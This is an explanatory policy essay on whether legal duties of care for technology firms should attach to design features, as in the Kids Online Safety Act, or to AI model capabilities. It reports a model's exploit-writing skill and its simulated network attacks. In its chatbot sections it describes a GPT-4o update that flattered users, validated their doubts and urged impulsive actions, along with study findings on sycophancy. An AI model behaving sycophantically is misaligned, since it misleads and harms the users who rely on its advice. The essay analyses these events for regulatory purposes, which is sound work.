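# Design features or model capabilities: what a technology duty of care should attach to

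## Duties of care, product features and model capabilities: the basic terms

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians and doctors owe one to patients, and courts have worked out most of what the duty requires case by case. More recently, legislators have begun to write such duties for technology companies into statutes. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a US bill, would require reasonable care over design features, such as autoplay and notifications, that keep minors on a platform. A comparable duty for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to specify what the developer must take care over.

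Features are easy to switch off without changing the rest of a service. Autoplay, for example, starts another video when one ends. According to YouTube's help page *Autoplay videos*, users can turn it off with a switch, which is off by default for those aged 13 to 17. Researchers can also measure the effect of turning it off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) found that disabling autoplay significantly reduced viewing among 76 US users.

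A model's skills can't be switched off individually the way a product feature can. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, when a user directed it to, the model could find and exploit previously undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. No setting removes the model's ability to exploit flaws and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

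### Negligence and foreseeability

Courts most often apply duties of care in negligence, a branch of tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful injury). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision by looking at a phone instead of the road. Whoever sues must ordinarily prove that the driver owed others a duty of reasonable care, that he breached it by acting carelessly, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law recognises that kind of injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough to justify holding the driver responsible, which typically means that he could reasonably have anticipated the injury. Under the recognised-injury requirement, courts have been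 less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue, and lost revenue may well be most of what a firm suffers when an attacker takes down its systems.

Foreseeability can be considered at more than one of these points. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, was adopted in 2010 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The law professor Mike Steenson (2023) explains that it moves foreseeability from the question of whether a duty exists to the question of whether the defendant breached it. Section 3, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions that would reduce it. In American courts, judges usually decide whether a duty exists and juries usually decide whether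 it was breached, so this change usually leaves foreseeability to the jury.

Whether a danger is foreseeable also depends on how much detail a defendant has to foresee. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Anyone following the field could foresee that models would improve at this, but a jump of that size between two models was much harder to predict. A duty that covers "foreseeable" dangers easily reaches the Mythos case if a general expectation of improvement is enough, but perhaps not at all if the developer must have expected this skill at this level.

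### Judgment after an injury, and a duty written in advance

In an ordinary negligence suit, a judge or jury decides only after an injury what reasonable care required of that particular defendant in relation to that injury. A trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 applied this process to product features. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, claimed that addiction to them had led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. According to The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026), her lawyers focused on the platforms' design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute of 1996, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors therefore had to consider how the companies structure feeds and draw users back, not the content of particular posts and videos.

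The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and assigned them 70% and 30% of the responsibility. Damages came to $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The judgment came about fourteen years after the plaintiff first used YouTube, and it settles only her case. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, counted more than 1,500 similar cases, which the outcome could guide but would not determine.

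A statute can reverse this order. The legislature specifies who owes the duty and what it covers, and the duty binds from the day the statute takes effect. The legislature can list precautions or leave a regulator to judge what is reasonable, and it can let that regulator act before anyone is harmed. It can also define wrongs other than carelessness. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about whether the company had misled the public on safety. In a federal statute, Congress can also displace state tort law entirely or leave parts of it in place, which determines whether an injured person can still sue.

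Wording matters more in a statute that applies before any injury. The plaintiff in Los Angeles had to prove that the design had hurt her, which tied the case to something specific. A regulator enforcing a duty in advance has no injury to work back from, so only duty and breach remain of the four elements, and the regulator has to find both in the text.

### Design defects and the Hand formula

Under product liability law, injured people can also sue sellers of defective products, generally without having to prove that the seller was careless. A product can be defective in its design, meaning that every unit is dangerous because of how the maker planned it. New Jersey Courts give jurors the example of a food slicer with no interlock, a device that stops the blade when someone removes the guard to clean it. In some cases jurors ask whether the danger went against what a user would reasonably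 expect, and in others they weigh the product's risks against its usefulness.

The Restatement's volume on products liability ties the weighing of risks to an alternative design. In the wording that CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* quotes, a design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Such an alternative is a safer design that the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost. *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by the volume's drafters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, defends the requirement as the majority position in American case law, though one that applies in most design cases rather than all. The inquiry can be narrow. A note in another instruction from the New Jersey Courts quotes the scholar David Owen, for whom the basic issue is whether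 the maker was right or wrong, on balance, to leave out one particular feature that the plaintiff proposes. The interlock fits this inquiry well because the plaintiff can describe it, an engineer can estimate its cost, and the slicer still works with it installed.

What counts as acceptable cost has a well-known formula. It comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge, the Anna C, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for twenty-one hours and nobody aboard noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is due when

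B < P × L.

Invented figures for the slicer illustrate the calculation. Suppose one machine in 500 injures someone during its working life and an injury costs $50,000. P × L is then 0.002 × $50,000, or $100 per machine. An interlock that costs $40 and prevents four in five injuries saves $80 of expected harm, so the maker should fit it. The remaining injuries come to $20 per machine. A $30 sensor that halved them would save $10, so the maker may leave it out. The comparison is always between the cost of one more precaution and the harm it would prevent beyond those already in place.

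Hand applied the formula modestly. He wrote that there could be no general rule about absent attendants, since the danger changes with the weather and the crowding of the harbour. He held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner did not have to foresee the actual accident, only that somebody might handle the moorings carelessly in a busy wartime harbour.

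The formula depends on a reliable estimate of P. A slicer maker can base its estimate on past injuries, but a developer with a new kind of model has no such record. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, P × L is $1 million, and at 1 in 100 it is $100 million. The formula therefore requires a $20 million precaution at the higher probability but not at the lower, and honest experts could easily disagree that much about the probability.

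### How a developer makes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Good prediction draws on grammar, facts and some grasp of how programs work, and the weights come to encode all of these together, without a labelled part for each. The developer's choices at this stage are broad, chiefly which data to use, how large to make the model and how much computing power to use.

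Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or dangerous requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a person or a program scores them, for example by checking whether the code runs. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Given how this training works, Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is narrower than it may sound. Anthropic may not have aimed to train the model to write exploits, but it presumably aimed to improve the model's code, and a system that understands code well enough to repair it has much of the skill needed to break it. The statement is also a developer's account of its own training, which outsiders cannot readily check.

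Evaluation means structured tests, run by the developer and sometimes by others, of what the model can do or tends to do. In controlled tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after testers directed it to attack and gave it network access. The developer also adds safeguards, some by further training and some as separate software around the model. Release makes the model available outside the company. If users reach it through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can later tighten the filters or withdraw access. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and train it further. In practice the stages overlap. Developers test during training, return to fine-tuning after a bad result, and often use a model internally before release.

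### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is what a model can do when competently prompted, equipped with tools or further trained, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Meta built its Code World Model for programming, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives it a score of 23.8% on a difficult virology test on which human experts scored 22.0%. The margin of error is about six points, so the model and the experts effectively tied, which is surprising for a coding model.

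A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted or by default, such as flattering its user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that a model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. For instance, it may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refrain. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for unsafe tendencies, roughly supports this, finding a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety. Capability is therefore a weak guide to how a model will behave. Developers also do not choose every propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes unsafe tendencies that emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them.

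A safeguard limits what users can get from a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview at first only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons. The restriction limited who could use that skill without changing the skill itself. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because a refusal is a propensity, meaning something the model tends to do, but the developer puts it there as a safeguard, and it is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned.

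The distinction affects how one reads a test. A model that declines to answer looks less capable than it is, so some evaluators test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals. Even then, the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questions about hypothetical situations are also a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent, inside software that lets it run commands and act over time. The model and the deployed system (the model with its safeguards, tools, interface and access rules) are therefore separate things a duty might attach to, alongside the developer's whole conduct and customers' uses of the product.

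Whichever of these a drafter picks, the duty has to apply to decisions that people at the company make during training, evaluation and release. At training, the developer decides whether to start a run, on which data, at what scale and with what rewards. At evaluation, it decides which dangerous abilities to look for, how hard testers should try to bring them out, and what result would change its plans. At release, it decides who gets the model, in what form and behind which safeguards, having made a similar decision earlier about its own use. The developer knows least about the model's abilities when it has the most freedom to change them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers had already spent several weeks using the model to look for software flaws, and any precaution that required training it differently would have meant redoing part of the work.

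## How the Kids Online Safety Act attaches its duty to design features

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), which Congress has not passed, would require a platform to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent or reduce seven kinds of harm to minors. This duty, in section 102(a), would apply where a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could reasonably have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it. The wording is from the present version, S. 1748, as Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025.

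On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee adopted a substitute text by Blackburn and sent it to the full Senate, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The duty appears unchanged from the 2025 text. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) quotes the same operative words from the amended bill and outlines the same harms. Its account of the services covered, the knowledge standard and the deadlines for answering reports of harm also matches the 2025 text. The sponsors had narrowed the duty in earlier rounds, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal’s Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Anyone borrowing the clause should still check it against the substitute, because a short summary can miss a changed word.

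### Who owes the duty, and over what

The duty applies to "covered platforms", meaning online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. An online platform is a public-facing site or app that mainly provides a forum for user-created content, and a minor is anyone under 17. Exemptions cover email, broadband and some video-conferencing services, non-profit organisations, schools, libraries, many news and sports sites, and products that mainly work as business-to-business software. A developer that sells an AI model to other companies for use in their own systems would probably fall within the business-software exemption. Congress is handling consumer chatbots mostly in separate bills.

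A platform owes the section 102 duty if minors are likely to use its service and the harms to them are foreseeable, even if it does not know that a particular user is a minor.

A design feature is any feature or component that will "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors" on the platform. The bill gives seven examples:

- infinite scrolling or autoplay
- rewards for frequent use, time spent or activity
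- notifications and push alerts
- badges and other visual awards for the same things
- "personalized design features", meaning automated systems, recommendation systems among them, that draw on users' personal data and increase use
- in-game purchases
- filters that alter a person's appearance

The general definition depends on whether a component makes minors use the platform more, regardless of why the company built it or whether it looks dangerous. A company can measure this effect by switching the component off for a random group of users and comparing their time on the service with everyone else's, as large platforms routinely do when they change a product.

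The bill defines design features by their effect on use, which makes the category very wide. A faster search function would probably qualify, as would anything else that makes a service more pleasant. This breadth causes few problems on its own, because the duty applies only if the feature also contributes to a listed harm. In other cases, the definition is too narrow. A profile page that shows strangers which school a child attends could help an abuser find the child without increasing the child's use of the platform, so it might not count as a design feature. Missing components are even harder to fit into the definition. If a game has no way to block an adult who keeps messaging children, that gap is hard to describe as a component that increases use. The bill deals with some of these dangers in a separate list of required safeguards.

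Appearance filters are presumably on the Act's list of examples because of worries about body image, and a regulator could pursue them more easily if every filter counted automatically. But the examples illustrate a definition that depends on use, so a platform could argue that a filter nobody spends extra time on falls outside it, and courts would have to settle the question.

The duty applies to both the "creation and implementation" of a design feature, so it continues after the feature is built. For autoplay, it covers the decision to build the feature and later decisions, such as whether it is on by default, for which ages, and how long it runs before it stops. A platform that buys its notification system from a supplier still implements it, and one that built a harmless feature years ago may breach the duty by putting it to a riskier use. The word "any" means that the platform owes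 care over each feature separately, so it could not easily defend a harmful feed by pointing to good parental controls elsewhere.

### The seven harms and the two tests

The platform must take care to prevent and mitigate these harms to minors:

1. eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
2. depressive and anxiety disorders, if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and the disorder is related to compulsive usage
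3. patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
4. physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
5. sexual exploitation and abuse, which the bill ties to specific federal crimes
6. the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
7. financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Compulsive usage means persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, eating, learning or socialising.

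The Act's list of harms specifies how precisely a platform must be able to foresee harm, a question ordinary negligence leaves open. The platform must be able to foresee eating disorders among its young users, but not that a particular girl will stop eating after a particular week of videos. Section 102 doesn't cover unlisted harms, however foreseeable they are.

The foreseeability test is objective, but it concerns what was foreseeable "by the covered platform", which suggests that a company's own data count. A firm whose researchers have found that teenagers sleep less after a redesign can foresee more than a firm that has never studied the question. This gives companies some reason not to do such research, and Section 102 by itself does little to counter that because it does not require any testing.

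The contribution test is looser than the but-for causation required in negligence suits, because a feature can contribute to a disorder that has other causes and might have developed anyway. A regulator would also not have to trace a particular child's disorder to the feature, because the test concerns harms to minors in general.

In a hypothetical case, a video app starts another clip whenever one ends, and its own staff have found that 14-year-olds often watch past midnight on school nights. Autoplay is a design feature because it increases time spent on the app. Lost sleep from repeated late viewing suggests compulsive usage, one of the listed harms. The staff's finding makes the harm foreseeable, and most people would accept that autoplay contributes to it. The remaining question is what reasonable care requires. The company could turn autoplay off by default for minors, stop it after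 an hour or disable it at night, and the lost viewing from each option can be estimated. Section 102 has no formula for choosing among them, so a court would probably use the usual negligence factors of likelihood, severity and burden.

Compulsive usage fits the clause unusually well because a design feature, by definition, increases use, and the harm is excessive use. The link is less direct for other harms on the list, such as drug sales. At the committee meeting in August, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, spoke of young people in Washington state who had died of fentanyl poisoning after getting pills through dealers on Snapchat, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). The dealer's offer is the dealer's own act, so an enforcer would have to find a component that both increases minors' use and helps dealers reach them,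 perhaps a system that suggests new contacts.

### Carve-outs and default safeguards

Under two rules of construction in section 102(b)(1), the duty does not require a platform to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", or from reaching information about preventing or mitigating the listed harms. A platform can therefore show results to a 15-year-old who searches for "how to lose weight fast" without breaching the duty. If it then fills her feed with extreme dieting videos for the next month, the exception for requested content does not protect the platform, because she requested none of them.

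Section 102(b)(2) bars government bodies from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoint users express in protected speech. An attorney general could not, for example, pursue a platform because its feed favours one side of an argument about gender identity. The provision does not mention subject matter, although courts applying the First Amendment are suspicious of restrictions based on either. An enforcer who objected to recommendations about dieting, whatever their viewpoint, would not obviously break this rule, but a court might still stop the case on constitutional grounds.

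Section 103 instead lists safeguards that a platform must provide to any user it knows is a minor, including when the circumstances fairly imply that knowledge. The platform must let minors limit who can contact them, hide their personal data from other users, and restrict the sharing of their location. It must limit by default the features that increase use, such as infinite scrolling, autoplay, time-based rewards and notifications. It must give minors a prominent option to turn off personalised recommendations and still see content in chronological order. Each safeguard defaults to the most protective setting the platform offers, unless a parent changes it. Video games do not have to interrupt a level to comply.

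Section 103 specifies the precaution, so compliance is fairly easy to check, but the law goes out of date when platforms invent something new. Section 102 leaves the precaution open, so it can reach features that do not yet exist, but it leaves more room for argument about what counts as reasonable. Using both makes sense when legislators can already name some of the dangerous components and expect more. Inspectors can also test a default setting, which matters because the Congressional Research Service mentions a study in which some platforms' existing child-safety features did not work as described.

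### Why the drafters chose features

Section 230 was an obstacle for the drafters, as it was for the plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The First Amendment separately protects most speech from government penalties, including much speech that is bad for teenagers. Congress could amend Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment by statute. A duty that covers the platform's own design avoids part of both obstacles.

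In the leading case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a suit over a Snapchat filter that printed a user's current speed over a photo or video. Three young people died when their car left the road at very high speed, shortly after one of them had opened the app with the filter on. Their parents claimed that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a badly designed product, and that Snap could have met its duty without editing or removing anything its users posted. It did not decide whether Snap was negligent.

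KOSA might not have helped the parents in *Lemmon*, because reckless driving is not one of its seven harms and a car crash is not obviously "physical violence". *Lemmon* established that a design choice can be the company's own conduct. KOSA's sponsors then applied that idea to different injuries, and mostly to design features that work by holding users' attention.

The First Amendment position is less settled. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes three levels of review that courts use. Laws that restrict speech because of its content face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. A law that affects speech without regard to content usually gets intermediate scrutiny and survives if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that restricts no protected speech needs only a conceivable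 rational basis, and courts have placed some limits on platform design in that category. But a platform may be expressing itself when it decides what to show and in what order, as the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

Some features on KOSA's list are probably more open to challenge than others. A rule against push alerts at two in the morning applies to every alert, regardless of its content. A rule about recommendation systems concerns how speech is selected and ordered, which is much closer to what an editor does. Many of the bill's supporters also consider the recommendation feed its most important component.

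### The free-speech objection

Opponents say a duty over design will work as a duty over content. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who has done most to stall the bill in the Senate, argues that platforms would restrict constitutionally protected material to avoid liability and become government-directed moderators, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu's publication that the bill lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes the bill on First Amendment grounds. Senator Edward Markey voted for the bill in committee but then warned in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that officials could turn it against LGBTQ+ young people.

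Blumenthal replies that the bill concerns design and is "content neutral", and he has said that neither the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, nor state attorneys general could use it to sue over speech. The carve-outs give his position some support, as did an earlier revision, after which some LGBTQ+ groups dropped their opposition, Connecticut Public reports.

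The reply is quite strong for compulsive usage, because autoplay can keep a child awake whatever the videos show, and a platform can fix that without reviewing any of them. It is weak for eating disorders, because a recommendation system contributes to them mainly by recommending particular videos. The simplest precaution may therefore be to remove the whole topic from teenagers' feeds, including recovery advice. The viewpoint rule restrains enforcers, but it cannot stop a nervous company from removing more than it needs to. The bill's own wording also gives the critics some support. Section 103 leaves platforms free to block "harmful material to minors as described in section 102(a)", although that clause is supposed to concern only design.

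A second complaint is that platforms will have to find out which users are minors. The bill says it does not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some operators might verify ages anyway to be sure of complying, while others might change the service for everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, would prefer that Congress limit data collection. This would reduce the personal data that feeds depend on, and no one would have to judge which features cause which harms.

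### What courts and experiments show about single features

The 2026 verdicts are reasonable evidence that a jury can decide a case about design, but weaker evidence that it can judge one feature at a time. The Los Angeles damages award did not include separate amounts for autoplay, notifications or the feed. The New Mexico verdict concerned misleading the public about safety, so it is of little use in drafting a design duty.

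Meta's settlement with a group of states, announced in August 2026, goes into more detail about remedies. If a court approves, Meta would pay up to about $17 billion and change Facebook and Instagram. According to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*, the changes include limits on minors' use, stronger protection against harmful content, expanded parental controls, and better systems for detecting users under 18 and removing children under 13. Some of these changes regulate design features, as KOSA would, but the content protections and age detection go beyond that. The states evidently thought that fixing features alone would leave too much undone, though the terms of a settlement reflect what Meta would accept as well as what works.

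Experiments show most clearly what one component does. Netflix users watched less when they lost autoplay, and that kind of effect makes something a design feature under the bill. In a far larger experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting adults from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. Their samples had about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users of the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

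Section 103 would give minors nearly the same switch. The result is encouraging for the definition of a design feature, but it also suggests that the less engaging version isn't necessarily healthier, because removing the ranking system also removed some filtering.

In a two-week experiment published in 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone users to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got three batches a day reported better mood, closer attention and more control over their phones. Those who got none saw few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. If these results carry over to teenagers, reasonable care would mean changing when notifications arrive, and a law that simply banned them would do worse.

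None of these experiments measured clinical disorders in minors, which the contribution test would need for the gravest harms on KOSA's list. Such a study would have to follow children for much longer than three months, and few ethics boards would let researchers leave half of them exposed to something they suspected of causing eating disorders. Enforcers would have to combine short experiments on use with surveys, company documents and expert testimony. Still, they and the company could usually agree on which component was in dispute, and the company could change it and measure the effect. This is a large part of why features are a workable unit for a duty.

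### The House and Australia choose other units

The House of Representatives passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, H.R. 7757, on 29 June 2026 by 266 votes to 117. Its version of KOSA replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" suited to their size and complexity. These would address four harms: severe threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, sales and use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm from deception. The list no longer includes eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety or compulsive usage.

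The House bill attaches its duty of care to a company's procedures, so an investigator would begin by checking what the company has written down and whether its staff follow it. Supporters of the Senate version think this is far too easy to satisfy. Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill* reports their argument that companies could comply through policy paperwork and settings changes without facing the legal exposure that might change their incentives. That is a fair worry about procedures in general, but the House bill would also require platforms to limit features that encourage compulsive usage by known minors, undergo an independent audit every year and send the results to the FTC. Both bills would leave states free to pass stronger protections.

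The House bill covers fewer services. A covered platform must, among other things, exist primarily to share user-generated content and use personal information for advertising or recommendations. The House bill might therefore not cover some games, messaging apps and streaming services that the Senate bill does. The House bill's knowledge standard looks stricter on companies, since "should have known" is enough. House supporters say dropping the duty avoids censorship and First Amendment problems. They have removed the harms most likely to depend on what a teenager reads or watches, which answers the strongest part of the free-speech objection, but those harms are also what brought many of the parents to Congress.

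In November 2026, by contrast, Australia's parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, an amendment to the Online Safety Act that requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms from content and conduct as well as platform features. Companies that breach it face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Users can also opt out of personalised recommendations in their default feeds.

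Australia's duty attaches to something close to the whole service. An enforcer who traces a harm to a dealer's messages, a cruel video or a notification schedule does not first have to decide whether the source is a component that increases use. Australia's written constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so the drafters had less reason to separate design from content. The broader duty also creates more uncertainty for companies and gives the regulator more power. DIGI, a lobby group for technology companies, calls the law too vague, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship".

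It is less clear whether the Australian duty covers AI services. A service that answers users directly could cause harm through its content and features, but coverage depends on which categories of service in the Online Safety Act carry the new duty. Coverage is plausible, because Australia's online safety regulator had already applied one of the Act's older categories, "designated internet services", to some generative AI services in a 2024 industry standard. A drafter who wants certainty would do better to name AI systems in the statute.

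### The bills in December 2026

Neither American bill is law. KOSA had 75 cosponsors in August, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Paul objected. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it to pass the Senate text. They argued that a settlement with one company could not protect children across the industry.

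The annual defence bill looked like another route for online safety measures in the last weeks of the session. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had put a different measure into an amendment to the bill. The measure would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Liability would depend on the company's state of mind and conduct, with no need to identify a design feature.

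The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then dies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. That may improve the prospects of the Senate's duty of care, since more House Democrats than Republicans opposed the KIDS Act, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill and start again in committee.

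## Chatbots: when a trained behaviour is treated as a design feature

Some parts of a consumer chatbot fit the Kids Online Safety Act's idea of a design feature well. Programmers build ChatGPT's voice modes, ready-made personas, notifications and the memory that lets it draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI can switch any of these off without retraining the model.

In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, randomly assigned 981 people to use the chatbot for four weeks by text, through a neutral voice or through a more engaging one. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Heavier use of any version was associated with more loneliness and dependence. However, participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more.

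Most of the lawsuits arose from propensities that chatbots acquired in training, such as flattering users, professing love or going along with talk of suicide. They are not separate parts of the chatbot. Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable answers.

Developers can also influence a propensity without further training by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A persona is often little more than such a prompt, which an engineer can edit in minutes without changing the model's weights. A drafter therefore can't tell from users' experience alone which of a chatbot's traits are built and which are trained, because the same affectionate manner could come from the prompt or from training.

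### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a trained behaviour going wrong in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes such updates by fine-tuning the model and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

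The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers. This was the company's own early assessment, and outsiders don't have the training records to check it.

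OpenAI then put the new model through four kinds of review:

- Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which tries a new version on a small share of users, they seemed to like the model.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users.
- Experienced staff who chatted with the model found that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

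None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. Managers relied on the good test results despite the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking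 a launch.

### Does "design feature" describe it?

Sycophancy probably increases use, which KOSA requires of a design feature. In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version left people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

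The participants were adults, the results come from a single conversation, and a stated wish to return is weaker evidence than actual use. Still, people liked the version that gave them worse advice, and much the same pattern misled OpenAI in its A/B test. A company that relied on users' ratings would tend to make its chatbot more sycophantic without intending to.

It's harder to say which component caused this in April 2025. The new reward signal is the obvious candidate, but it was part of the training process, and users never encountered it as a feature of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the company had owed reasonable care over each change separately, it could have produced favourable test results for each. The changes caused the trouble in combination, and a duty over "any design feature" does not obviously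 cover a combination.

The remedy also differed from switching off autoplay, because OpenAI removed the sycophancy by withdrawing the whole update, including whatever the other changes had improved. But the edit to the system prompt was a quick and easy partial remedy, and a plaintiff could present it as a reasonable alternative design, at least for the days before the rollback.

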